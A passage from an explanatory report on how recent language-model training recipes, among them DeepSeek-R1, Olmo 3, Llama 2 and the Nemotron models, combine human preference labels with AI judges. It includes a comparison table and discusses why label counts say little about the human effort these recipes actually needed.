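Several newer recipes rely on AI judges, older human datasets or both. For helpfulness, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes 66,000 pairs made by prompting an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. For safety, it describes 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe under written guidelines. The labellers could have been human or AI.

*Olmo 3* (2025) combines pairs judged by GPT-4.1 with pairs that need no judge because a large model's answer is always treated as better than a small model's, as in the earlier test by Melikidze and colleagues. Both kinds of pair favour long answers, because the judge tends to choose them and the larger model tends to write them.

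NVIDIA's recipes reuse human labels from its public HelpSteer datasets. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) lists 82,000 pairs, about 50,000 of them from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. For many of the rest, the developers had a stronger model write a bad response and a weaker one a good response. This keeps the reward model from simply learning to recognise the stronger model's style.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses human labels to train an AI judge that writes out its reasoning before scoring two responses. The training data are HelpSteer3, synthetic safety examples, and part of a set of 140,000 Chatbot Arena votes. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same data and the same kind of judge, which compares every pair of responses that the policy writes to a prompt.

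| System | Year | Human labels and their source | Use of AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 33,207 rankings from contractors | None |
| Constitutional AI | 2022 | 135,296 comparisons from crowd workers | 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 1,418,091 comparisons from paid annotators, plus public data | Small part of the public data |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 2025 | None for helpfulness | 66,000 pairs for helpfulness |
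| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 2025 | Under 500,000 checked pairs from a small team | Labelling and filtering 26 million pairs |
| *Olmo 3* | 2025 | None among the listed sources | Judging pairs for DPO |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | 2025 | About 50,000 pairs from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | Model-written pairs with labels fixed in advance |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | 2026 | HelpSteer3 and some Chatbot Arena votes | Judging responses during training |

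### Why the counts don't measure a saving

Each row of the table shows a mixture that worked, so its count of human-labelled pairs is an upper limit on what that recipe needed, given its starting model and the rest of its training. The limit may be very loose. A system that performs well with 50,000 pairs might have needed only 5,000.

Comparing rows is even less reliable. *Nemotron-Cascade* used about 28 times fewer human-labelled pairs than Llama 2, but it also had a better starting model and different goals, and it needed labels for a reward model in only one stage of its training, so the difference can't all be attributed to cheap labels. Developers also choose how many labels to buy according to their budgets and deadlines. Meta stopped collecting labels while accuracy was still rising, so its total isn't the point at which more labels stop helping.

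The records show more clearly what people still do when AI judges do most of the labelling. People write principles and prompts, check the hard pairs, supply examples for the judge and evaluate the final model. But published recipes mostly describe systems that worked. A developer who removed too many human labels and got a poor model would have less reason to publish the numbers.

### Older human labels inside AI judges

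An AI judge has often learned from human comparisons itself, so a low count of new labels may leave out human comparisons collected earlier. *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, for example, adds no new human comparisons to the preference data of *Nemotron 3 Nano*, but its judge depends on tens of thousands of human labels from HelpSteer3 and on votes from Chatbot Arena.

Dependence on human comparisons can be harder to see when the judge is a general chatbot. *Olmo 3* used GPT-4.1 as its judge. OpenAI made GPT-4.1 and had earlier trained InstructGPT on human rankings, so human feedback probably shaped GPT-4.1 too. The pairs that need no judge still rely on a large model writing better responses than a small one, and some of that quality may come from earlier preference training.

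The versions of Constitutional AI differ in how much hidden human feedback they use. In the main version, the judge was a language model trained only on ordinary text. In another version, the judge had been trained on human helpfulness comparisons and reasoned in writing before choosing. In both versions, a model with the same helpfulness training wrote the revised answers used earlier in the recipe.

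Whether to count the human labels used to train an existing judge depends on the question. A developer who can download the judge only has to budget for new labels. But an estimate of how many human comparisons preference learning needs in total has to include the old ones. If ten developers use a judge trained on 40,000 human comparisons, each could report zero new labels, although all ten systems depend on the same 40,000.

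Old labels are also less useful for a new purpose. A judge trained on general chat may be poor at predicting which medical summaries specialists prefer, so a developer in that field may have to pay for new comparisons.

### What developers leave out

To calculate the full human effort, a reader would need to know how many labels were used for training, how many for evaluation, and how many to choose or test the judge, as well as how many the developer discarded and how long each label took.

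*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores large developers on how much they reveal about their models, gives an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The 2025 edition added new criteria and scored some companies for the first time, which may explain part of the fall. Training data was among the subjects companies revealed least about, so the table above leans towards developers who publish their recipes. The mixtures behind other leading models may be quite different.
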